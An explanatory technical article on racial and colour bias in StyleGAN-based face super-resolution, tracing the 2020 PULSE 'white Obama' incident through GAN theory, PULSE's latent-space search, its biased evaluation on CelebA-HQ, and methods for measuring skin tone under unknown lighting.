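# Dataset imbalance and colour bias in face super-resolution with StyleGAN

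## Background: the Obama image, face super-resolution and StyleGAN

In June 2020, a free online tool called Face Depixelizer turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, the first Black president of the United States, into a sharp portrait of a white man. The tool performs face super-resolution, which produces a detailed image of a face from a small or blurred one. It combines two pieces of research software, StyleGAN and PULSE. StyleGAN, which the chip company NVIDIA developed in 2018, generates photorealistic faces of people who do not exist. PULSE, an algorithm from Duke University, searches among those faces for one that matches the small picture when shrunk to the same size. The Obama portrait set off a long argument about racial bias in AI, and researchers never agreed on where the bias in this case came from. The AI Incident Database's entry on the event, *Incident 165*, notes that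 disagreement.

### The event and the first answers

Duke University had announced PULSE earlier that month, ahead of a computer vision conference held from 14 to 19 June. In the press release, *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020), the researchers said the system could enlarge a face from 16 by 16 pixels to 1024 by 1024 in a few seconds, while earlier methods could enlarge one by a factor of eight. They also warned that the system could not identify anyone.

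Denis Malimonov, a programmer with no stated link to the Duke team, created the code repository for Face Depixelizer on the day the conference ended, according to Ecosyste.ms' index entry *Face-Depixelizer*. His version ran in a web browser, so people could try PULSE without installing anything. Many of them uploaded images of video game characters. PetaPixel's *This AI Turns Pixel Faces Into ‘Photos’* (2020), published on 20 June, shows lifelike versions of the heroes of *Doom* and *Wolfenstein* alongside the Obama picture, which a Twitter user called Chicken3gg had posted the same day. The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) describes the man in the output as having white skin, blue eyes and brown hair, whereas Obama has dark skin, brown eyes and black hair.

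Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, ran PULSE on a home computer to check that the picture was real. Ness's own photograph and one of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez both came back looking white. Vice reported the same for the actress Lucy Liu. According to the article *Image Resolution in Black and White*, Ness also tried a photograph of Kamala Harris, then a senator, with a similar result, and some women's faces came back as men's.

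These are a handful of pictures that people posted because they were striking. PULSE starts each search from a random point and can return a different face every time, so the examples show that the shift happens but not how often. Better evidence came from the PULSE team, whose first response, on the project's GitHub page, conceded that PULSE produced white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color". The team thought the bias was probably inherited from the photographs used to train StyleGAN, but said there could be other factors it did not know of. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) quotes the statement. The researchers told Vice that they had never trained PULSE on any dataset and had used StyleGAN as it was.

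The team had missed the problem because it tested the tool on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that is almost 90 percent white, where a drift toward white faces hardly shows. Sachit Menon, who is Indian and one of the two lead authors, told The Register about trying the tool on a photograph of himself: "Sometimes it worked, but a lot of the times it would make me white." The team then added a section on bias to its paper, along with a model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and where it fails.

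### Why many sharp images fit one small image

Shrinking an image discards information. Suppose each pixel in the small image is the average of a block of four pixels in the large one. A block with brightness values 90, 110, 90 and 110 averages to 100, but so does a block of four 100s, or one with 20, 180, 60 and 140. Someone who sees only the 100 cannot tell which block it came from.

At PULSE's largest scale factor, each pixel in the small image corresponds to a block of 64 by 64, or 4,096, pixels in the large one. A 16 by 16 image has 256 pixels and a 1024 by 1024 image has 1,048,576. For each colour channel, the small image therefore gives 256 equations for 1,048,576 unknowns, which leaves 1,048,320 independent ways to change the large image without changing the small one. (PULSE uses bicubic downscaling, a weighted average over neighbouring pixels, but the count is the same.) Mathematicians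 call a problem like this ill-posed because the data do not determine a single answer.

Nearly all of those million-pixel solutions are noise. Requiring the output to look like a photograph of a face removes most of them, but a great many remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) writes the remaining set as M ∩ R, where R is the set of images that shrink to the input and M is the set of images that look real. The original photograph always belongs to this set, but the input can't be used to tell it apart from the other members. The paper includes several visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small image.

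Older methods dealt with the ambiguity by averaging. Their designers trained a network on pairs of small and large images and penalised the squared difference, pixel by pixel, between its output and the true large image. The output that minimises this penalty is a weighted average of all the plausible originals, which is blurry wherever those faces differ, especially in hair and skin texture. PULSE produces one sharp face instead, but most of the detail in that face has to come from somewhere other than the input. Fabian Offert, in Zentralwerkstatt's *There Is No (Real Life) Use Case for Face Super Resolution*, calls the result a hallucination "to a degree", meaning a best guess based on the faces the generator can produce.

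### GANs, StyleGAN and FFHQ

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It pits two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers, z, and turns it into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a real training image and not one of the generator's. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks play for the same quantity, where E stands for an average:

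V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over training images and the second over random inputs z. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it, until D can no longer distinguish training images from generated ones.

For the matter of bias, one result in the 2014 paper is worth spelling out. If p_data(x) is how common an image is among the training data and p_g(x) is how common it is in the generator's output, the best possible discriminator is

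D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose one kind of face makes up 10 percent of the training photographs but only 5 percent of the output. D* for these faces is 10/15, or two thirds, so the discriminator rates them as more likely real than generated, and the generator can lower V by making more of them. It can no longer do so once the two shares are equal and D* is one half everywhere. An ideal GAN therefore reproduces the proportions of its training set, including any imbalance. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is always optimal, which no real system has. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different inputs to the same image and loses variety. This is now usually called mode collapse, a term that covers any case where a generator produces some kinds of image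 in its training data too rarely or not at all.

The list z is a latent vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. In StyleGAN, described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), a latent vector has 512 numbers. A network of eight layers converts it into another list of 512 numbers. A second network of 18 layers then builds the picture, from a grid of 4 by 4 up to 1024 by 1024, and at every layer the converted list sets how strongly each visual feature appears. Random noise at each layer adds details such as stray hairs and pores.

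Because the list acts separately on each layer, Karras and colleagues could mix two faces. Copying the settings of the coarsest layers from one face to another transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses, but the second face kept its own eye colour, hair colour and lighting colours. Copying the settings of the finest layers transferred mainly the colour scheme. StyleGAN can therefore, to a fair extent, change a face's colours without changing its shape.

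Karras and colleagues also assembled the photographs, a dataset called Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ). It holds 70,000 face images of 1024 by 1024 pixels from the photo-sharing site Flickr, all under permissive licences. Software found, aligned and cropped the faces and filtered out poor ones, and paid online workers removed the occasional statue or painting. NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ*, the dataset's public page, says the images vary considerably in age and ethnicity but also that the set inherits "all the biases" of Flickr. The accompanying data file gives each photograph's author, licence, dates and facial landmarks but not race or skin tone, so anyone who wants to know how these are distributed in FFHQ has to label the faces afterwards. NVIDIA nonetheless treated the set's variety as a safeguard. Its *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, which covers StyleGAN's successor, names the use of FFHQ as the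 company's measure against unwanted bias.

### Skin tone, perceived race and identity

"PULSE turned Obama white" can mean that the skin got lighter, that viewers would put the face in a different racial category, or that the man in the picture is no longer Obama. People in the 2020 debate often switched between these meanings.

Identity is the easiest issue to set aside, because PULSE does not try to recover the person in the photo. It generates an imaginary face that fits the pixels, as both Malimonov and the Duke researchers said. People objected because the output showed a Black man as white. A picture of a different Black man would also have shown the wrong person, but it probably would not have caused an uproar.

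*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness (2019)* distinguishes between racial identity (how people classify themselves), observed race (the category others assign to them) and phenotype (their physical features). These can differ for the same person, and observed race also depends on the observer. A generated face doesn't belong to a person who could self-identify, so it can only have a perceived race, the category that viewers or a classifier assign to it.

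Software can measure skin tone in an image. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) use lightness, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, and add a hue angle that runs from red toward yellow. They measure apparent skin colour, which changes with the lighting and the camera's colour cast, and leave the measurement of true skin colour to dermatologists. Researchers often use skin tone as a proxy for race because race labels are sensitive and frequently missing. The proxy is rough, since Thong and colleagues point out that skin colour varies widely within an ethnic group and that two groups can share a tone but differ in hue.

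Measures of perceived race and skin tone can give different results when auditing text-to-image generators. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave three generators 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and collected 100 images for each. They used a Google model to assign every face to a racial category and measured skin tone separately. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from US census figures on perceived race but had the widest range of skin tones, so measuring tone alone would have missed the mismatch with the census.

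In the Obama image, the skin, hair, eyes, perceived race and identity all changed at once, so the example is vivid but makes it hard to work out what went wrong.

### Candidate causes

The input may be part of the problem. If 256 pixels do not determine skin colour or perceived race, any method has to infer them and will sometimes be wrong.

The PULSE team first suspected the training data, as did Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, whose remark started a public dispute. Others doubted that the data fully explained the result. Offert noted that FFHQ is more diverse than PULSE's output would suggest, and credited Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau and Tom White with pointing to mode collapse. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search, having used a different search method with the same StyleGAN and found more non-white faces for the same pixelated image of Obama. Menon and colleagues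 consider several versions of this explanation in their revised paper. PULSE might search only a region of the latent space with few faces of colour, it might fail to find a match more often for some groups than for others, or it might be able to reach faces of colour but still not select them.

These explanations are compatible, but they predict different results. If lost information were the only cause, errors should go both ways, and some pixelated white faces should be reconstructed with dark skin. If the training data are a cause, a generator trained on a balanced set should change skin colour less. If mode collapse is a cause, StyleGAN's random output should contain a smaller share of faces of colour than FFHQ, even before any search. If the search is a cause, changing it while keeping the same generator should change the mix of faces. Klingemann saw this, but only in a few images made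 from a single input.

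## How PULSE searches for a matching face

PULSE leaves StyleGAN unchanged and adjusts only the latent vector until the generated face, when shrunk, matches the input. The input affects the result only through that comparison.

### The search, step by step

Menon and colleagues supply a script that finds the face in a photograph, moves it to the position that faces have in FFHQ, and shrinks it. The search then runs as a loop:

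1. Choose a random starting point in the latent space.
2. Run StyleGAN to generate a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels from that point.
3. Shrink the face to the size of the input.
4. Measure the difference between the shrunken face and the input.
5. Adjust the latent vector slightly to reduce the difference.
6. Go back to step 2, for 100 steps in all.

The measure in step 4 is the downscaling loss. In its squared form it is

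L = ‖DS(G(z)) − I_LR‖²

where G(z) is the generated face, DS is the shrinking operation and I_LR is the low-resolution input. If a pixel in the input has a brightness of 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shrunken face has 0.55 in the same place, that pixel adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the total. The original photograph does not appear in the formula, so PULSE can run on a small image whose original no longer exists.

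Step 5 uses gradient descent. StyleGAN and the shrinking operation are both differentiable, so software can calculate how much a tiny change in each number in the latent vector would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the numbers at once in the direction that lowers the loss. Menon and colleagues used a learning rate, or step size, of 0.4, and a full search took about five seconds on one NVIDIA V100 graphics processor.

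A face counts as a match if its loss is at most 0.001, so the match is close but not exact. As an average over pixels, this threshold corresponds to a typical brightness error of about 0.03, or 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

The first public version of the code did not enforce this limit and returned a face at the end of the search even if it matched badly. The history of *PULSE.py* (2020), the main code file, shows that Alexandru Damian, one of the two lead authors, added a check on 20 June 2020. The Obama picture appeared on Twitter that same day, and Malimonov had set up Face Depixelizer a day earlier, so the picture probably came from a version without the check. The portrait alone does not show whether it met the limit. Even the corrected code can return a face that exceeds the limit, because it checks the lowest loss from any of the 100 steps but returns the face from the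 last step.

The face PULSE returns depends heavily on its random starting point. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* (2020) reports an experiment that repeatedly searched for the same image with different methods. Most returned nearly the same face every time, but PULSE returned widely different ones, and after an unlucky start the face looked very different from the input. Menon and colleagues regard the variety as an advantage, and they produce smaller variations by redrawing StyleGAN's random noise. But a person who runs the program once gets one face, with no indication of how different the next one might be.

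### Why squared error gives a blurred face

The blur in the output of older methods follows from the squared-error penalty in their training. Suppose many different originals I could lie behind one small image, and let m be their average, weighted by how likely each one is. If the network outputs an image s, its expected penalty splits into two parts:

E‖I − s‖² = E‖I − m‖² + ‖m − s‖²

The first part measures how much the possible originals differ from one another, which the network can't change. The second part is zero only when s equals m, so the best possible output under this penalty is the average image, m.

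Averaging the possible originals blurs fine detail, as a single pixel illustrates. Suppose the pixel has a value of 20 in half of the possible originals, where it falls on a dark strand of hair, and 180 in the other half, where it falls on bare skin. A guess of 20 is exactly right half the time and wrong by 160 the other half, for an average squared error of 12,800. A guess of 100 is always wrong by 80, for an average of 6,400. The guess of 100 therefore gets the lower penalty, although none of the possible originals has that value. Over a whole head of hair, this produces a smooth grey-brown area with no strands. Menon and colleagues point out that a better network design cannot fix this, because the blur comes from the penalty. The weights in the average also depend on the training photographs, so kinds of face that are common in them count for more.

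Some later methods add a discriminator that penalises unrealistic output. One is FSRGAN, a face super-resolution network that Menon and colleagues used for comparison. Its training still includes the squared error, so its output is a compromise between the average face and a realistic one, with some blur left in the detailed areas.

PULSE avoids the average by considering only images that StyleGAN can generate. The search starts from a random face that is already sharp, and the face stays sharp as the search changes it into others. For the pixel in the example, the search ends with either a strand of hair or bare skin. A sharp face must also have a particular skin tone, so the search settles on one, as it does for everything else that the small image leaves open.

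This restriction also helps PULSE tolerate damaged images. Menon and colleagues gave it small images to which they had added random noise, motion blur or scattered black and white pixels. StyleGAN does not generate noisy faces, so the search settled on clean faces that came close to the damaged input and, when shrunk, roughly matched the undamaged image. PULSE in effect replaces its input with something StyleGAN can make. This is useful when it removes camera noise, but it would be harmful if StyleGAN had trouble making the person's actual features.

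### Why the search stays on a sphere

Besides being restricted to StyleGAN's outputs, the search has to stay among vectors like those the generator received in training. A generator accepts any list of numbers, and many lists produce garbage. For most GANs, the training vectors come from a Gaussian distribution, in which each of the d numbers is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

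To keep the search in a likely region, an earlier method by Bora, Jalal and colleagues penalised the squared length of the vector. They did this because the probability density of a Gaussian is highest at the origin, where every number is zero, and is proportional to e^(−r²/2) at distance r. However, the penalty pulls the search toward the origin, where random draws almost never land.

Few random vectors fall near the origin because the region there has so little volume. The square of each number averages 1, so the squared length of a vector with d numbers averages d, and its length is close to √d. StyleGAN's vectors have 512 numbers, so their lengths are close to √512, or about 22.6. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2d), here 32, so the length itself has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. About 95 percent of random vectors have lengths between 21.2 and 24.0.

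The same result follows from density and volume. The surface area of a sphere of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^(d−1). The chance of drawing a vector of length r is proportional to this area times the density, or r^(d−1) · e^(−r²/2), which peaks where r² = d − 1. The *typicality addendum* (2020), a technical note on high-dimensional probability, gives this peak as √(d−1) and identifies the distribution of lengths as a chi distribution. The most likely length is zero in one dimension and √511, also about 22.6, in 512 dimensions.

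Menon and colleagues call this the "soap bubble" effect, because almost all the probability sits in a thin shell. They replaced the Gaussian with a uniform distribution on the sphere of radius √d. After each step of gradient descent, PULSE moves the latent vector back onto the sphere, so the vector can point in any direction but keeps a length typical of a Gaussian sample.

A sphere describes StyleGAN's own input almost exactly. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) introduced NVIDIA's previous face generator, which took its latent vectors from random points on a 512-dimensional sphere, and StyleGAN also normalises its input. However, PULSE does not search among those inputs.

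### StyleGAN's layers and the 18 copies

StyleGAN starts every face from the same 4 by 4 by 512 block of numbers. The synthesis network, which draws the picture, enlarges this block in stages, with two of its 18 layers at each resolution. Apart from random noise, all differences between faces come from the style inputs to each layer.

These instructions come from w, the list into which StyleGAN's first network, the mapping network, converts the latent vector z. Each of the 18 layers receives a copy of w. At each layer, a small learned transformation converts w into a scale y_s and an offset y_b for every feature map. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each position. Karras and colleagues apply them as follows:

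AdaIN(x_i, y) = y_s,i · (x_i − μ(x_i)) / σ(x_i) + y_b,i

Here x_i is the i-th feature map, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. The formula replaces the map's overall strength with a new one. Since the next layer does the same, each copy of w controls its own layer and has little effect on the others.

The mapping network exists because z has a fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains no long-haired men. Every point on the sphere has to produce some face, so the generator must bend the space of z until the missing combination disappears. Each combination of features also has to take up the same share of the space as it does of the training photographs, so a kind of face that makes up 5 percent of FFHQ should occupy about 5 percent of the sphere. The space of w has no fixed distribution, which lets the network straighten out the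 features and spread them more evenly.

Menon and colleagues first searched over z but got poor results, and found that the space did not contain enough different faces to match the inputs. A rough count makes this plausible, since a 16 by 16 colour image has 768 values to match and z has only 512 numbers. An alternative is to ignore the mapping network and give each of the 18 layers its own vector, for a total of 9,216 numbers. Abdal, Qin and Wonka had done this in Image2StyleGAN, and could reproduce pictures of cats with a generator trained on human faces. A search with that much freedom can match almost any input, but it no longer guarantees a realistic face.

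PULSE allows StyleGAN's layers to receive 18 different vectors. Karras and colleagues found that image quality falls as the layers receive more unrelated vectors. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. StyleGAN scored 4.40 with one vector for all layers, 5.11 with two, 6.88 with three and 9.03 with four. The version they tested had been trained on mixtures, with two vectors used for 90 percent of its training images.

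The compromise is an extra penalty that Menon and colleagues call the cross loss. For vectors v₁ to v₁₈ it is

CROSS = Σ |v_i − v_j|²

with the sum running over all 153 pairs. The loss is zero when all 18 vectors are equal, as in ordinary StyleGAN, and rises as they move apart. Since PULSE keeps its vectors on a sphere, the team used a version that replaces straight-line distance with the angle θ between two vectors:

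GEOCROSS = Σ θ(v_i, v_j)²

The search then lowers the downscaling loss and the cross loss together. The downscaling loss pulls the search toward faces that match the input, and the cross loss pulls it toward faces that StyleGAN would make by itself. In the usual setting, the code starts with 18 independent random vectors. Such vectors are almost at right angles to one another in 512 dimensions, so they begin far apart and the cross loss has to draw them together within the 100 steps.

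One more step connects the sphere to the 18 vectors. The mapping network's outputs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so a sphere would be the wrong shape for them. The network's last operation is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Menon and colleagues noticed that undoing this operation, by multiplying the negative numbers by 5, made the distribution look roughly Gaussian. *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey of methods for finding an image's latent vector, treats the result as a separate latent space. The PULSE code runs a million random vectors through the mapping network, undoes the leaky ReLU, and records the mean and standard deviation of each of the 512 numbers. During a search, it takes a point on the sphere, rescales it with those means and standard deviations, and applies the leaky ReLU.

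This fit is rough because it treats the 512 numbers as independent, although the mapping network may well produce numbers that rise and fall together. *Mining the manifolds of deep generative models for multiple data-consistent solutions* (2022) reports a statistical test of the Gaussian assumption on three StyleGAN models, two for medical scans and the face model that PULSE used, which showed the assumption to be inaccurate. The researchers warned that the sphere could make it harder to find images that fit the input, and they proposed a replacement called PULSE++. *Improved StyleGAN Embedding* likewise describes the restricted space as giving high-quality faces but excluding more than it needs to. If the excluded faces belonged disproportionately to one group, the constraint itself would cause bias. Menon and colleagues later checked this possibility by changing the radius, which had no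 visible effect.

PULSE could also adjust the random noise at each layer, which gave it a little more freedom in its search. When the team optimised all the noise inputs, the faces became unrealistic. For the pictures in the paper, they optimised only the first five to seven, which slightly changed the shape of the face, and left the others at their random values.

### What the original evaluation measured

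Menon and colleagues tested PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* introduced. NVIDIA's researchers made it from the 202,599 photographs in an older dataset, CelebA. They ran each photograph through a network that removes compression artifacts and another that enlarges images by a factor of four, then cropped it around the face. They kept the 30,000 images that scored best on an automatic test of image quality. The "real" photographs in the PULSE evaluation had therefore already been through a super-resolution network.

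In the main experiment, 40 raters each scored the quality of 240 images from 1 to 5. The images were real photographs and the outputs of five enlargement methods, all at 128 by 128 pixels because the competing methods could not produce higher resolutions. The table also includes two standard measures of how closely an output resembles the original: PSNR, which is based on the squared error per pixel, and SSIM, which compares local structure. Higher values are better in every column.

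| Method | Mean opinion score | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 3.74 | – | – |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 | 0.55 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 | 0.66 |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 | 0.74 |
| Bicubic enlargement | 1.34 | 23.40 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbour (visible blocks) | 1.01 | 21.78 | 0.51 |

PULSE came within 0.14 points of the real photographs. Menon and colleagues attribute the photographs' low score to visible artifacts in some of them, which NVIDIA's processing may have caused. At the full 1024 by 1024 size, PULSE's faces scored better than the real ones on an automatic measure of naturalness, at 2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better.

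PULSE scored worse on resemblance to the original than bicubic enlargement, the ordinary smooth scaling in photo software. The team put these scores in an appendix and wrote that they had no meaningful implications, since PULSE does not try to recover the original. That describes the method fairly, and squared error does favour blurry images. But the team's conclusions therefore left out the only measures that compared the output with the person in the photograph.

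PULSE also never failed in these experiments, meaning that every search found a face within the tolerance of 0.001. This shows only that StyleGAN could always produce some face that fitted the pixels.

### Why the bias did not show

The model card's figure of almost 90 percent white faces in CelebA-HQ seems to come from Kärkkäinen and Joo's *FairFace* (2019). They had annotators label the race of 3,000 random faces from each dataset that lacked such labels, and found that celebrity datasets leaned heavily toward white faces. But they examined CelebA rather than CelebA-HQ, and NVIDIA's selection of the best 30,000 images could have changed the proportions, so "almost 90 percent" is best read as an estimate.

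A method that turned every face white would still produce the right racial category nine times out of ten on a test set that is 90 percent white, but only one time in seven on a set with seven racial categories in equal numbers. The opinion test had 40 images for each method, of which only about four would have shown people of colour if the sample was typical. A reader looking through the results could easily have attributed a few pale faces to chance.

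A balanced test set alone would not have solved the problem, because none of the team's measures recorded skin tone or perceived race before and after upscaling. A sharp, convincing picture of a white man can score highly for quality even if the small image came from a photograph of a Black man. If the picture matches the small image when downscaled, the downscaling loss is low and the picture is not counted as a failure. PSNR would reflect some of the change in colour, but it combines that with other differences, such as misplaced hairs, and averages the result over the whole test set.

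In the conference version of the PULSE paper, Menon and colleagues worried that a GAN might not cover the full range of its training data, but dismissed the concern because they had seen no "practical manifestation" of it in their experiments. In the revised version, they still reported seeing none but added that bias in the test might explain why. They also noted that CelebA-HQ was the accepted benchmark for face super-resolution, so other groups could be missing the same problem.

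### The model card's limits on use

The conference paper named consumer photography and photo and video restoration as applications of face super-resolution. In the model card, Menon and colleagues describe PULSE much more narrowly, as a proof of concept for generating several large images from one small one, and the version with StyleGAN's faces "purely as an art project". For future evaluations, they recommend FairFace, a dataset with seven racial categories in roughly equal numbers, over CelebA-HQ. They would also like a test set with labels for skin type, lighting and camera, and acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to study combinations such as race and gender together.

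The card also repeats the team's warning against using PULSE for identification, saying it "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image". The card's claim that PULSE shows nobody can recognise a face from a low-resolution image goes too far. Many faces fit a given set of 256 pixels, but many more do not, so someone with a short list of candidates could use the small image to rule some out.

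## Why a few pixels cannot settle skin colour

PULSE can invent pores and strands of hair, but it has little freedom to lighten a whole face. Its output must closely match the input when shrunk to the same size, so the average red, green and blue values of each block of 64 by 64 output pixels must be roughly those of the corresponding input pixel. A face that meets the tolerance is therefore about as dark overall as the original photograph, even if viewers see a white man in it.

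### How a light face fits dark pixels

The tolerance leaves room for some lightening. The limit of 0.001 is an average over the whole image, so the error can be larger in some areas than in others. If skin covers a quarter of the 256 input pixels and the rest match exactly, each skin pixel can be off by 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 16 levels out of 255. For a medium grey, that is about 6 points on the 100-point lightness scale. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) found a gap of 13 points between the average face lightness of Black and White volunteers, and the tolerance could cover about half of it.

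A larger change needs a different arrangement inside the blocks. Suppose an input pixel on the side of the face has a brightness of 0.30. In the original photograph, all 4,096 pixels in that block might show brown skin at 0.30. But a block with light skin at 0.60 in 40 percent of its area and shadow or dark hair at 0.10 in the other 60 percent has the same average:

0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30

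About 1,640 pixels in the block now show light skin, and the shrunken image is no different.

Other features can most easily offset a change in skin colour at the edge of the face, where one block can contain cheek, hair and background. A slightly lower hairline or a darker wall there makes up for lighter skin. In an example from Menon and colleagues, PULSE matched two dark pixels on a diagonal in the input with a messy patch of hair. Their model card lists lighting, background and hairstyle among the factors that might affect results, but their experiments compared groups only by race and gender.

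### Skin reflectance and light

In the middle of a forehead there is usually no hair or background to absorb the darkness, but there is still the light. The brightness of a patch of skin is a product:

brightness = reflectance × light

Reflectance, which graphics researchers call albedo, is the share of incoming light that skin reflects. Brightness is reflectance multiplied by the amount of light, so a brightness of 0.3 can come from light skin in dim light (0.6 × 0.5) or dark skin in full light (0.3 × 1.0). Doubling the light and halving the reflectance always gives the same brightness. This applies to physical light. Image files store brightness on a curve, so the stored numbers do not multiply as neatly. Each colour channel has its own reflectance and light level, so skin under a yellowish lamp can look the same as yellower skin.

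The ambiguity between skin colour and lighting exists in sharp photographs too, so shrinking does not cause it. Extra pixels show where the shadows fall, and so where the light comes from, but not how strong it is. The surroundings help more, because a white shirt or a second face gives the viewer something to compare the face with. PULSE's preparation script removes much of this context by cropping the photograph around the face, and shrinking reduces the rest to a few pixels.

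The formula cannot distinguish light skin in dim light from dark skin in bright light. If a method consistently picks one, the preference comes from its assumptions about faces and lighting.

### Estimating skin tone when the light is unknown

Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, studied this problem in software that builds a 3D avatar from a photograph. The software has to estimate the skin's reflectance so that the avatar looks right in new lighting. To score the estimates, the researchers used the individual typology angle (ITA), a measure from dermatology:

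ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is perceptual lightness, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). A higher angle means lighter skin. The usual cut-offs of 55, 41, 28, 10 and −30 degrees divide skin into six classes, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

Feng and colleagues bought 206 head scans that a company had captured in uniform light, so they knew the approximate reflectance. They chose scans that roughly balanced skin colours and rendered them in 50 lighting environments, with three heads in each scene, which gave 721 images with 2,163 faces. For each method they reported the average ITA error and a bias score. The bias score is the standard deviation of the errors across the six classes, so a method that was equally wrong for every class would score zero.

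Five of the six existing methods tested had errors of 47 to 84 degrees on the darkest skin. Most of the six relied on a statistical model of facial colour built from the faces of 200 white people, and for dark faces these methods tended to estimate dim light rather than dark skin.

The sixth, GANFIT, erred in the opposite direction, by 12 degrees on the darkest skin and 95 on the lightest. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its training textures, which came from dimmer conditions and still contained shading. So the same ambiguity can make faces too light or too dark, depending on the training data.

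Their own network, TRUST, first estimates the strength and colour of the light from the whole photograph. It then uses that estimate and the cropped face to estimate reflectance. Training penalises the network for giving different lighting estimates to two faces in the same picture. The team also replaced the usual colour model with one built from 54 scans that cover the full range of skin tones. The table gives errors in degrees.

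| Method | Average error | Bias score | Lightest skin (I) | Darkest skin (VI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANFIT | 62.3 | 31.8 | 94.8 | 11.6 |
| DECA | 28.7 | 29.2 | 9.3 | 84.1 |
| MGCNet | 21.4 | 17.6 | 20.0 | 55.3 |
| TRUST with the colour model from white faces | 16.2 | 15.3 | 12.4 | 46.4 |
| TRUST with the balanced colour model | 13.9 | 2.8 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Both changes helped. In a separate comparison, a version that estimated the light from face crops alone had a bias score of 6.6, against 2.6 for the full network, although the average error barely differed. Going back to the colour model built from white faces hurt the results more, mostly on dark skin. *High-Fidelity Facial Albedo Estimation via Texture Quantization* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a later method on the same benchmark. That method did worst on classes I and VI, which the researchers attribute to an uneven mix of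 skin colours in their training photographs.

TRUST's average error of 14 degrees is still as wide as class II, so an estimate can easily fall in the wrong class. The benchmark also consists of rendered images. Feng and colleagues had no measured reflectance for real photographs, so they could only show examples.

Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *True to Tone?*, applied TRUST to 827 studio portraits and used the resulting colours on a digital human. For colour sampled from the cheeks, the correction cut the median ITA error from 29 to 15 degrees. The error was still much larger for dark skin, falling only from 57 to 42 degrees in class VI, and the renderings mostly came out too light. Some of this gap may come from how ITA is calculated, because with a b* of 18, one point of lightness changes the ITA by about 3 degrees when L* is 50 but by only 1.4 degrees when L* is 70.

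### Scales for skin tone

ITA works well with an instrument that supplies its own light, but in an ordinary photograph it depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 has an ITA of 40 degrees and belongs to class III. If the light drops by half, L* falls to about 48 and b* to about 14, which gives an ITA of −7 degrees and puts the same skin in class V.

ITA also leaves out a*, the axis from green to red. Thong and colleagues point out that its inventors designed it to describe how white skin tans, and acknowledged the missing axis themselves. The hue angle that Thong's team uses alongside L* includes it:

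h* = arctan(b* / a*)

Thong and colleagues count skin as light if L* is above 60 and as yellowish, rather than reddish, if the hue angle is above 55 degrees. Dimming the light shrinks a* and b* by the same factor, so their ratio, which determines the hue angle, stays the same. When they used relighting software to change the direction and strength of the light on a face, L* changed by up to 6 points while the hue angle stayed stable. A coloured lamp, make-up or a flushed face can still change the hue angle.

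Their software also sorts the skin pixels into five groups by colour and ignores the two darkest, to exclude beards and shadows. If a PULSE output has light skin with heavy shadows, the software measures mostly the lit part, so it could report lighter skin even though the average colour of every block is unchanged.

The Fitzpatrick scale, which fairness researchers use widely, has six types, from skin that always burns to skin that never does. It began as a way to set doses of ultraviolet therapy for white patients, and the two darkest types came later. Howard and colleagues compared it with readings from a colormeter, a hand-held sensor that lights a small patch of skin and records its colour. Among 345 volunteers, self-reported Fitzpatrick type explained 48 percent of the variation in skin lightness, while self-reported race explained 72 percent. Within each racial group, Fitzpatrick type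 was only weakly related to lightness. In computer vision, annotators usually assign the type from a photograph. Howard and colleagues object that this is not a Fitzpatrick type, because a photograph does not show how skin reacts to the sun.

The Monk scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk developed, describes visible colour directly with ten swatches. It covers dark skin in more detail, but annotators still have to discount the lighting. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) introduced a set of 1,515 images to train them to do this. The images show 19 people in varied lighting, and Monk picked the one that best represents each person's tone.

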